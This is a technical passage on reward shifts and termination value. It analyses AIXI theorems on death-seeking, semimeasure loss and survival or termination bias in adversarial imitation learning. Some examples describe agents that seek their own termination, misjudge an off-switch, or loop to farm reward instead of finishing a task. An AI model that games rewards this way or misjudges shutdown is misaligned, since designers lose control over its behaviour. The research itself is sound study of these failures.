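Theorem 7 covers only death that is both certain and immediate, so it does not prove that agents with positive rewards always avoid death. Suppose that γ is 0.9, no reward is negative, and a safe action gives 0.05 per step forever, for a value of 0.5. A second action kills the agent immediately with a probability of 90% but otherwise gives 1 per step forever. Its value is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so AIμ prefers it to the safe action. AIμ would also prefer a third action that gives a reward of 1 and then leads to certain death one step later.

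Theorem 8 has the same restriction. If no action leads to certain death, negative rewards don't always make AIμ prefer the more dangerous action. For example, a safe action that gives -0.1 per step is worth -1. The alternative gives -0.9 per step, with a chance of death before each reward. If that chance is 20%, the alternative is worth -2.57, so AIμ chooses the safe action. At 50%, the alternative is worth -0.82, so AIμ chooses it instead. The two actions are worth the same when the chance is about 44%.

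The paper's summary of Theorem 8 is slightly too broad. The introduction states that AIμ will seek death when the reward range is [-1,0], which includes 0, but the theorem and its proof require every reward to be strictly negative. If the agent can idle safely at a reward of 0 forever, idling and certain death both have a value of 0, and the definition of AIμ allows either choice. The assumption that some action has a non-zero value doesn't rule out this tie, because that action could be a third one worth -1. Moving the top of the range slightly below zero breaks the tie. With rewards of at most -0.01 and γ at 0.9, surviving forever is worth at most -0.1, which is less than death's value of 0.

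Unlike AIμ, AIXI never meets the condition of either theorem by its own estimate. Its mixture, ξ, includes models that give every percept some probability after any history, so the semimeasure loss of ξ is always below 1. AIXI therefore always chooses between degrees of risk, and its estimates of those risks change with experience.

### The perilous environment

The position of the reward range affects how much risk an agent will take even when no reward is negative. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, while the risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a discount weight of 2⁻ᵗ. This is equivalent to using γ = 1/2 and halving all values, and the halving doesn't change how policies are ranked.

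Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. With the risky action, the chance of surviving to collect the reward at step t is also 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe action is better. Both actions have the same expected reward on the next step, since half of 2 is 1, but the risky policy is likely to miss the later rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter use this example to illustrate the recursive value function and don't shift the rewards in this example. If a designer subtracts c from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 1 - c, because its discount weights add up to 1. The risky policy's weights, multiplied by the chances of survival, add up to 1/3, so its value is (2 - c)/3. The two values are equal when c is 1/2.

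| Shift c | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 3 | -2 | -1 | -2 | -0.333 |

Once c exceeds 1/2, the agent prefers the risky action. For c between 1/2 and 1, it accepts an even chance of death at every step even though both rewards are still positive, which they remain until c reaches 1. Theorem 7 still holds in this range. If the agent also had an action that led to certain death, it would avoid that action and keep taking the risky one.

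The same calculation gives the highest risk the agent will accept. Let q be the chance that the risky action ends the run. That action is then worth (2 - c)(1 - q)/(1 + q), and for c below 1 it beats the safe action as long as q is less than

1/(3 - 2c).

With no shift, the agent accepts a risk of death of up to 33%, which is why it turned down a 50% risk. Subtracting c = 0.8 from both rewards raises the limit to 71%. Adding 1 to both lowers it to 20%, and adding 10 lowers it to about 4%. When c is 1, the safe action has a reward of zero and the agent accepts any risk short of certain death. When c is above 2, both rewards are negative and a higher chance of death makes the risky action better.

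Researchers who work on universal agents usually assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Leike and Hutter do. The perilous environment's rewards of 1 and 2 don't fit this range, but a designer could make them fit in two ways. Halving them gives 0.5 and 1, so the safe policy is worth 0.5, the risky one is worth 0.333, and the agent plays safe. Subtracting 1 gives 0 and 1, so the safe policy is worth 0, the risky one is still worth 0.333, and the agent takes the risk.

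## What a learning agent believes about its own end

In the perilous environment, the agent knows that the risky action ends the run half the time. AIXI has to estimate such probabilities from experience, and a termination value influences its choices only to the extent that it expects its actions to affect when the run ends.

Somewhat underestimating the risk of termination can change an agent's decision. Suppose a learning agent gives 60% weight to the true model of the perilous environment and 40% to a model in which the risky action is harmless. Always taking the risk is worth 0.667 in the first model and 2 in the second, for a weighted average of 1.2. Playing safe is worth 1 in both, so the agent takes a risk that AIμ, which knows the true model, would refuse.

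### Survival as evidence of safety

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its percept probabilities add up to 1 after every history, and risky otherwise. Their Theorem 9 shows that in any safe environment that a program can compute, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This estimate is the amount by which the percept probabilities of AIXI's mixture ξ fall short of 1. Those probabilities approach the true ones, which add up to 1, so the shortfall tends to zero.

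For risky environments, the paper compares the true environment μ with its normalised twin, the version of μ that Solomonoff normalisation produces. The can robot's model loses 0.2 at each step, so each percept is 0.8 times as probable in the original as in the twin. Whichever percept arrives, the odds on the original against the twin therefore fall to 0.8 times what they were. In general the factor is 1 minus the semimeasure loss at that step, so after t steps

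odds on the risky model = prior odds × (1-L₁)(1-L₂)…(1-Lₜ).

No factor exceeds 1, so the odds can never rise (Theorem 10). The only event that would count in favour of the risky model is the agent's death, and a dead agent doesn't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues, following Bostrom, call this an "observation selection effect" because the agent sees only histories in which it is still running.

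Suppose the true risk is 10% per step and the agent starts with even odds on the risky model, so it first estimates the risk at 5%. After it survives 20 steps, those odds fall to 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The risky model then has a weight of 10.8%, and the agent estimates the risk at about 1.1%, although the true risk is still 10%.

The agent's reasoning is correct. If 2,000 such agents start out, half in the risky environment and half in its twin, then after 20 steps about 122 are still running in the risky environment and all 1,000 are still running in the twin, so 10.8% of the survivors face the risk. Each survivor assigns that same probability to the risky model. This belief is right on average over the prior, but far too optimistic for the 122 survivors in the risky environment.

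A prior that favours the risky model only delays the effect. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, and the twin's program may be longer because it has to include the normalisation. If it is 10 bits longer, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the risky model. At a risk of 10% per step, the odds are about even after 66 steps.

### When nobody survives forever

Theorem 11 shows that in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along any sequence of actions, "regardless of the true death-probability", as the paper's introduction puts it. The proof adds up the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of the twin over all steps. The expected total is at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the twin's shortest program, or about 69 if that program is 100 bits long. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink to zero,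 so ξ converges to the twin and ξ's missing probability disappears. The bound relies on how AIXI weights models by program length, so the theorem doesn't extend to every Bayesian mixture.

Martin and colleagues state that this happens with μ-probability 1, but their proof supports convergence with probability 1 only in the twin, where the agent never dies. With a constant 10% risk of death at each step, the chance of surviving t steps is 0.9ᵗ, which tends to zero. A limit concerns only histories that go on forever, and μ gives those a total probability of 0. AIXI will almost certainly die before its estimate gets near the limit.

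The phrase means more when an agent in μ has some chance of surviving forever. If the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance is 1/2. But then the true risk also tends to zero, and AIXI's estimate is correct in the limit. This is true in general, because an agent can have a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks it faces have a finite sum, so they must tend to zero. The mistaken belief therefore occurs in finite runs, and Theorem 10, which holds for every finite history, describes it better than Theorem 11 does. If the risk is 10% at each step, a run yields nine percepts on average, and by the ninth AIXI's estimate of the risk has fallen from 5% to 2.8%.

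### Actions the agent never tries

The convergence holds only for the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other is a jump that kills the agent without producing a percept. AIXI never jumps, and on the safe path the cliff model and its twin make identical predictions. Their relative odds therefore never change, and after a million steps the agent still believes that a jump might kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI becomes sure of its immortality only "by taking risky actions and surviving".

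As an example of this asymmetry, suppose a jump kills with a probability of 99%, since certain death would leave no probabilities to normalise. With even odds between the cliff model and its twin, the agent puts the chance of dying from a jump at 49.5%, and this estimate doesn't change until it jumps. If a gust of wind pushes it over and it survives, that single percept lowers the estimate to about 1%.

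*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a general problem with agents that always take the best action under their current beliefs. If one wrong action can mean a permanent loss of future value, such an agent avoids that action and so doesn't explore enough to correct a biased prior. An agent using Thompson sampling draws a model at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that model were true, which does lead to enough exploration. But if the cliff's twin had a higher reward at the bottom, the Thompson sampling agent would jump whenever it drew the twin.

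A bad prior can also keep an agent in a fixed routine without any missing probability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of the programming language that sets AIXI's weights can make it misbehave drastically. One such choice gives a very short program to a model in which any departure from the routine brings a reward of 0 forever. The agent keeps to the routine and never finds out whether the model is right. When 0 is the lowest reward, this punishment is worth exactly as much as death. But the punishment's rewards arrive as percepts, so if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, they become -1 forever and remain the worst outcome, while death stays at 0 and becomes the best.

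In his 2014 essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger discusses a way to teach an agent caution that he attributes to Hutter. A human watches the agent and lowers its reward as it approaches a danger, such as when it starts to lift an anvil above its head. The agent can then learn to avoid approaching the danger without first being hit. Bensinger objects that the agent's experience gives no warning of some dangers until it is too late.

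### Failed attempts to end

For an agent with negative rewards, the selection effect works against a designer who wants it to stop. Suppose such an agent has an off-switch and considers two models equally likely. In one, each press has a 10% chance of ending the run, and in the other the switch is broken. A failed press brings a reward of -1, a step of work brings -0.9, and γ is 0.9. Working forever is worth -9. Pressing once more and then working forever is worth 0 if the press succeeds and -9.1 if it fails, so another press is worthwhile only while the agent's estimate of the chance of success is above 1.1%.

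Each failure multiplies the agent's odds that the switch works by 0.9. After 19 failures, it estimates the chance at 1.19% and presses again. After 20, the estimate is 1.08%, and the agent returns to work permanently. A working switch fails 20 times in a row in 12% of runs. In those runs, the agent never discovers its mistake, because its work provides no evidence about the switch. AIμ, which knows that the switch works, would keep pressing until it succeeded.

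AIXI has a single run, and no successor learns from its last step. Programs that train over many restarted runs, however, have endings in their data. When a run ends, the training algorithm records the last step, sets the value of whatever follows to zero and starts another run with the same program. A thousand steps at a risk of 10% contain about 100 endings, so the estimated risk settles near 10%. A trained program can therefore learn to respond fully to the termination value, whether that value makes ending attractive or unattractive. The selection effect still applies to endings that never occur in training, such as a kind of shutdown that operators use only after deployment.

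### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this treats a missing percept as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of dying. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of their paper from December 2025, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified this interpretation.

Wyeth's reasons appear in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, which calls the death reading "flawed in both directions". Probability tends to go missing after histories that a short program can describe. The agent's destruction may be one of these, but many others have nothing to do with destruction and only mark where a model breaks down. AIXI can also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. The theory places the agent outside its environment, so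 a model can predict an endless run of blank observations during which the agent's actions have no effect. Destruction would then be an ordinary end state, worth whatever reward the model predicts for the blank steps.

On Wyeth and Hutter's alternative view, a program that stops producing output has merely failed to predict what comes next. People use many rules like this, which apply in some situations but not others. In *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth study "sleeping experts", models that predict only at certain times, and argue that the ordinary universal distribution can make only weak use of them.

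The two readings start from the same probabilities. On the death reading, the probability missing after a history is the chance that the history stops there, while on the ignorance reading it belongs to continuations that the model doesn't specify. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) suggested treating finite histories as outcomes with their own probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter later worked this out rigorously, then presented the ignorance reading alongside it.

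Theorem 10 is much less odd on the ignorance reading. The odds still fall by the same factor at every step, but now this is because the twin assigned a higher probability to the percept that arrived, while the other model left part of its probability unassigned. This is the usual way a better predictor gains weight, and it doesn't depend on which agents survive to observe. The agent also doesn't face a hidden 10% risk, because the next percept arrives whether or not a particular model predicts it.

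### Valuing the worst continuation

A decision rule still needs a number for the unassigned probability. Wyeth and Hutter take theirs from imprecise probability theory, which represents incomplete knowledge by a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with what the agent knows. The credal set of a semimeasure contains every proper distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure does. For the can robot, the chance of a reward of 1 on the next step can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the reward is otherwise 0, so the expected reward on that step is also between 0.5 and 0.7.

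The Choquet integral is an average that also works for probabilities that fall short of 1. For a non-negative return f it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure ν guarantees to returns of at least b. For the can robot's next reward, this probability is 0.5 for every b above 0 and up to 1, and zero for higher b, so the integral is 0.5. That is the bottom of the range from 0.5 to 0.7. For the semimeasures in question and bounded returns, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected return in the credal set. An agent that maximises it picks the policy whose worst case is best. Wyeth describes the calculation with an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who takes the probability missing after each history and places it on the worst continuation of that history.

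Wyeth and Hutter prove that this gives the same value as the recursive value function, which values death at zero, if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative members. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the return, just like stopping. The can robot's value is 1.79 on both readings.

With negative rewards the readings part. When the designer subtracts 2 from the can robot's rewards, they become -1 and -2, and the worst continuation is -2 forever, which is worth -20 when γ is 0.9. The value of working becomes

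V = 0.5(-1 + 0.9V) + 0.3(-2 + 0.9V) + 0.2(-20),

which gives -18.21, exactly 20 less than before. An action after which all the probability is missing is worth -20, so the robot keeps working. On the death reading, working was worth -3.93 and that same action 0, so the robot switched itself off.

### Why shifts stop mattering

The can robot's result holds in general. Every distribution in a credal set is a proper probability distribution over infinite histories, so subtracting c from every reward lowers every expected return by c/(1-γ). Each policy's lowest expected return falls by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

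In the perilous environment, whose discount weights add up to 1, the safe policy is still worth 1. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the missing half of the probability now brings a reward of 1 forever instead of nothing. If the first reward arrives, it contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the rest of the run is worth half of V, so the value of always taking the risk is

V = ½(1 + ½V) + ½(1) = 4/3.

The risky policy is better by 1/3, whereas under the death reading it is worse by 1/3. After a shift of c, the two policies are worth 4/3 - c and 1 - c, so the gap stays at 1/3.

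The ignorance reading is equivalent to an end state that gives the lowest possible reward at every step. Shifting the rewards down lowers this one too. No outcome can be worse than receiving the lowest reward forever, so Theorem 8, under which AIμ with negative rewards seeks certain death, has no counterpart here.

The designer still influences the agent's choice through the list of possible rewards, and even a listed reward that the agent never receives can reverse that choice. Suppose the list for the perilous environment also contains 0, although neither action ever brings it. The worst continuation is then 0 forever, so the risky policy is worth 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, which is worth 1. More generally, if the lowest listed reward is m, the risky policy is worth (2 + 2m)/3, and the agent prefers it only when m is above 1/2.

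### What programs can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter see better computability as a point in favour of the ignorance reading. Their theorem covers any non-negative, continuous utility function that is defined on endless histories and that a program can approach from below. If a program can also approach the environment's probabilities from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value of the best policy, by working on all deterministic policies in parallel and keeping the highest value found so far. On the death reading this typically fails once some rewards are negative. On the ignorance reading a designer can add a constant to every reward to make the lowest 0, because this doesn't change the order of policies.

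The new theorem has little practical benefit. It doesn't improve on Leike and Hutter's method for finding a nearly optimal policy, which needs only approximations that converge, whether or not they do so from below. Convergence from below can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges. Hutter and colleagues give the convergence theorem for AIXItl, and its scope depends on the strength of the proof system AIXItl uses.

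### Doubts about pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep". Their main reservation is that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Murphy could just as well be a benefactor who places the missing probability on the best continuation. Preferences would still be independent of shifts, but an action that left all the probability missing would become one of the best available, as it is when missing probability is read as death and rewards are negative. The agent's preferences are therefore independent of shifts because the missing probability is spread over endless continuations, and the agent avoids missing probability because it is pessimistic.

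Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism but offers a technical one. For any simple history, there is a short program that behaves normally until that history occurs and produces the worst percepts from then on. The universal mixture gives this program considerable weight, so some pessimism is built in. But an equally short program produces the best percepts instead, which may point to a rule that weighs the worst case against the best. A reader of the post defended pessimism on the grounds that an agent can't steer what it is ignorant about, and outcomes it doesn't steer are likely to be much worse for it than those it does.

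In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the paper one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance. Any application to safety would come much later, and Wyeth doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### Removing the gap

A third option is to remove the missing probability by Solomonoff normalisation. In the perilous environment, the risky action then brings a reward of 2 every time, so always taking it has a value of 2.

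| Treatment of missing probability | Always playing safe | Always taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 - c | (2 - c)/3 | Safe if c is below 1/2, risky if above |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 - c | 4/3 - c | Risky |
| Normalisation | 1 - c | 2 - c | Risky |

Normalisation also makes preferences independent of shifts, but the agent then ignores the risk of death. If the missing half of the probability really is a chance of death, this agent gives up a policy worth 1 for one worth 2/3. A learning agent that treats the missing probability as death moves towards the normalised twin's belief as it survives (Theorem 10), while a normalised agent starts with that belief.

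Wyeth thinks the ignorance reading partly justifies normalisation, because probability that no program has assigned can go to the programs that make predictions. There is some evidence that this improves prediction. When every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before it and the others follow no computable pattern, the normalised universal distribution can learn to predict the repeated digits, while the original can fail to. But Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. For example, one could normalise the mixture, or normalise each model separately and then adjust the weights.

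Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, published on August 12, 2026, gives a more thorough solution. It constructs a mixture that contains only proper distributions, including every one that a program can compute. No algorithm can pick out the programs that define proper distributions, so the construction makes every program define one. It runs each program in stages and accepts its probabilities as long as they are consistent with a proper distribution. If the program stalls or its probabilities become inconsistent, a fixed rule supplies the rest. Programs that already define proper distributions keep their predictions unchanged.

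An algorithm can approximate this mixture with guesses that converge, which Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured to be impossible. It can't generally approximate the probabilities from below, but this may not matter much. A learning agent needs probabilities conditional on its history, and even for the standard mixture, an algorithm can approximate those only in the weaker sense of making guesses that converge.

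The construction is for predicting sequences, and Wyeth suggests it as a possible basis for AIXI. Such an agent's predictions would never have missing probability, so it could expect an end only as an explicit end state with its own percepts. The value of termination would follow from the rewards the models predict in that state, and shifting the reward of every percept would change those rewards too.

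## Trained agents that end too early or never finish

The clearest examples of trained agents responding to the termination value come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. The training program computes the reward from the recordings instead of getting it from the designer, and its formula fixes the reward range, often without regard to how runs end.

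### Rewards from a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method of this kind, trains an agent and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a situation and the action that followed came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it gets more reward by acting like the expert. The discriminator keeps retraining on the agent's latest behaviour.

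Two reward formulas are common. The first, -log(1-D), is never negative. With natural logarithms, it gives 2.30 when D is 0.9 and 0.11 when D is 0.1. The second, log D, is never positive, and gives -0.11 and -2.30 for the same two values. Both formulas give higher rewards to expert-like actions than to others, and when all runs have the same length, either one gives the agent a sound incentive to imitate the expert.

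When runs can end, GAIL implicitly gives the end state a reward of zero. Under the first formula, every further step earns more than ending does. This produces survival bias, a pull towards prolonging a run that comes from the sign of the rewards rather than the task. The second formula produces termination bias, the corresponding pull towards ending a run early. If the discriminator is completely unsure and outputs 0.5 everywhere, each step earns 0.693 under the first formula and -0.693 under the second. The agent's value is then its expected discounted run length multiplied by that reward.

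### Looping instead of finishing

Kostrikov and colleagues show survival bias in a task with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the run ends. Another agent returns once from the second state to the first before reaching the goal.

The visit frequencies determine what a perfect discriminator would output for this agent. Half of its steps lead from the first state to the second, as do half of the expert's, so D is 1/2 for that step. A quarter of its steps enter the goal, compared with half of the expert's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 for that step. Under -log(1-D), the three rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two because it uses base-10 logarithms, which scales all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison.)

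With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour has a higher return whenever γ exceeds about 0.73. If the rewards stayed the same, going back and forth forever would have a return of 34.8.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a threshold for an idealised discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for any other. Their agent copies the expert until it is one step from the goal, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one forever. It gives up the final reward R and instead receives

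γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1-γ²).

Looping is worth more than finishing, which is worth R, when the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At the more usual value of 0.99, it is worth about 50 times as much. In experiments with five small grid worlds, agents trained with the reward -log(1-D) kept going until the time limit in every one.

### When the bias looks like skill

Survival bias can also improve an agent's score. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, and a run ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every action. The agent therefore received a reward of 0.693 at every step, which taught it not to fall but gave it no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 on the task's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning,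 which trains a program to predict the expert's actions directly.

The same formula, -log(1-D), failed when the task was to finish quickly. People wearing virtual reality headsets controlled a simulated robot arm to record demonstrations of two tasks, reaching for one of three blocks and pushing one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, an agent trained with this formula completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. Completing the task would have ended the run and stopped the positive rewards.

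For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices. In five of the tasks, including Hopper, runs vary in length and longer runs tend to show better behaviour. When the end state's reward was left at zero, -log(1-D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. When they added an end state with a learned reward, the advantage disappeared. They concluded that the bias, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

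### Learning the reward of the end state

Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem with a learned end state. Their program adds an end state to every finished run, both the expert's and the agent's, and marks it so that the discriminator can recognise it and evaluate it like any other state. If the expert's runs reach the end state and the agent's don't, D is high there and the agent has a reason to finish. If the agent keeps falling over while the expert stays upright, D is low there and the agent has a reason to avoid ending.

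With this change, the robot-arm agent quickly learned from the same kind of human demonstrations. The agent learns the end state's value step by step, as it does for any other state. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the whole discounted total with the formula for an endless stream of rewards and adding it to the last reward, but found training much less stable.

The repair works less well when a run can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested this in three of their grid worlds. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or a patch of lava ends the run. The other two tasks, Empty and DoorKey, end only at the goal or at the time limit.

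The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -log(1-D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant -0.693 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D - log(1-D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant penalty contains no information about the expert, yet agents trained on it solved Empty every time because they could stop the penalties early only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, the agent with a learned end state opened the right door 26% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen randomly among four doors. Every ending leads to the same end state and so receives the same value from it. If that state has a reward of 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, it is worth 10 whichever door the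 agent opens. The discriminator can mark a wrong door as unlike the expert only through the reward for the step that opens it.

These results come from three training runs per method, with 20 test runs for each training run. The four-point gap between the last row and log D in GoToDoor is about two test runs out of 60, but the learned end state's deficit there is far larger. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the learned end state, which trains only on the agent's recent behaviour, while the original reuses old data. That change may explain some of its poor performance.

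### Rewards of both signs

The formula in the table's last row, log D - log(1-D), is positive when D is above 1/2 and negative when D is below it. Jena and colleagues propose it as a way to remove both biases without adding an end state. They again assume an idealised discriminator, which now gives R for an expert action and -R for any other. An agent that loops one step from the goal receives -R, then γR, then -γ²R and so on, for a total of -R/(1+γ). Finishing is always better because it brings R. Ending the run with a wrong action is also worse than finishing, because it brings -R on the last step.

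The argument about looping assumes that each wrong action lets the agent repeat only one right action. If a wrong action instead takes the agent two steps back along the expert's path, it can repeat two right actions for each wrong one. With γ at 0.99, this loop is worth about 32.7R, so survival bias returns even though the rewards have both signs.

Termination bias can return too, particularly early in training. If an agent matches the expert on a fraction m of its steps, its average reward per step is (2m-1)R. This is negative when the agent matches the expert on fewer than half of its steps, so ending the run looks better than continuing. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier method that uses the same formula. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its rewards are mostly negative and it often learns to end runs early instead of imitating the expert.

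Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found failures that fit this explanation. Wang compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert's is about 1. With GAIL, the PPO learning algorithm and five expert runs, the formula that gives rewards of both signs scored 0.01 on the four-legged Ant and approximately 0 on Hopper and Walker2d, while -log(1-D) scored between 1.01 and 1.10 on these tasks. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, rewards of both signs did poorly with PPO but very well with another learning algorithm, TD3.

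Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought, because the always-positive formula did well in every task, but the choice of tasks weakens this inference. In the four walking and hopping tasks where the formulas differed most, falling ends the run, so a bias towards survival helps. The other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, have fixed-length runs, and all eight formulas did well on them, as the formula V - cL predicts when all runs have the same length.

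Wang's results with another formula suggest that too much survival bias is harmful even in tasks where staying upright helps. A reward of D ranges from 0 to 1 and worked on all six tasks. A reward of eᴰ ranges from 1 to about 2.72, so even behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's earns at least 1 per step. With eᴰ, the score fell from 1.11 to about 0 on Ant and from 1.08 to 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang likewise suspects that the guaranteed reward interfered with early learning.

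The two repairs can work together. When Orsini and colleagues used a learned end state, the formula with both signs did best on every task with machine-generated demonstrations. With human demonstrations, -log(1-D) did better. The learned end state therefore removes most of the advantage that came from run length, but the choice of formula still matters.

### Isolating the bias

An agent's score on an ordinary task reflects both this bias and how well the agent imitates the expert. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests designed to separate the two. In both tests, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or leave for a third state that ends the run. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and -1 in EarlyTerm-, so an unbiased method should learn from the expert to stay in EarlyTerm+ and leave in EarlyTerm-.

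Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL, on these tests. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm-, and the third did the reverse. A published comparison that used only tasks like Hopper could therefore favour one implementation just because of the sign of its rewards.

The tests also revealed a problem in a method that learns rewards from preferences by comparing two segments of behaviour and learning to assign a higher total reward to the preferred one. On both EarlyTerm tests, its results varied from random to expert level between training runs. The segments all had the same length, and every step had the same true reward, so the comparisons contained no useful information. The learned reward kept its random initial value, which determined whether the agent stayed or left.

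This limitation applies whenever people compare segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every learned reward changes both totals by the same amount, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant. A designer can therefore learn which of two equally long segments people prefer without learning whether a longer run is better.

A simpler way to prevent the bias is to make every run the same length. *imitation* (2022), a paper on a library of imitation learning programs, recommends avoiding tasks with variable lengths because they have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's online documentation warns against them under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It also explains that designers use such tasks because ending a run once its outcome is clear speeds up training, since more of the data then comes from situations in which actions still matter.

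The bias also affects agents that don't imitate anyone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations, rewarding them for encountering outcomes they couldn't predict. The researchers noticed that the signal that a game has ended can reveal much of the game's true objective. In Breakout, where a player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for an agent to achieve a high score. With negative rewards, an agent tries to end the game as soon as possible.

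Burda and colleagues wanted to measure curiosity alone, so they removed the end-of-episode signal. Death then sent the agent back to the start of the game, so the value of dying was the value of playing on from there. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because the opening was familiar and offered little they couldn't predict. Avoiding an ending therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has a positive reward range and a termination value of zero.

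### The same problem in later methods

The 2018 and 2020 papers made the bias well known, but later methods reintroduced it. IQ-Learn, an imitation method from 2021, doesn't train a separate discriminator and derives its rewards from the values it learns. *LS-IQ* (2023) points out that this derivation again assumes that end states have zero value. On a test task, the IQ-Learn agent failed to reach the goal consistently because this assumption made the penalty for entering end states too small. LS-IQ corrects this by learning the end state's value. *RAPID* (2025), a system for flying drones at high speed using cameras, adopts LS-IQ and handles end states in a separate training step.

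Another approach is to choose the bias that suits the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes how positive learned rewards can keep a robot from completing manipulation tasks that end on success. An earlier method, coherent soft imitation learning, avoids this by calculating an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracting it from every reward, so that none is positive. This shift works when success is the easiest way to end a run, but it can go wrong when there are quicker endings, as the GoToDoor results show.

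*Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from a record of which states tend to follow which actions. It corrects a method that estimates how probable the goal is among the future states the agent observes. A failed run produces no further states, and the method does not account for the probability lost this way. Suppose an agent on a safe route never fails and spends 50% of its discounted future at the goal. On a risky route, it spends 60% of its observed future there, but failures remove half of its total future, so the true figure is 30%. The method rates the risky route higher because it compares only the observed futures.

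This mistake resembles that of a universal agent that normalises away its missing probability. The paper corrects it by tracking the lost probability during both value learning and policy improvement. The correction requires only one extra piece of information, which is whether each run ended in failure. In simulated navigation and walking tasks, it improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

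*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the loss of future reward part of the objective. Each action has a continuation probability, and a reward counts only if the modelled survival process has continued up to that step. In one version, the agent keeps acting after its rewards have stopped counting. The sign of the rewards matters here as well. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 1 is worth 10 if continuation is certain and 0.91 if it has a 50% probability at each step. With a reward of -1, the values are -10 and -0.91, so the agent would prefer the actions that the low continuation probability is meant to discourage.

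### Time limits that are not endings

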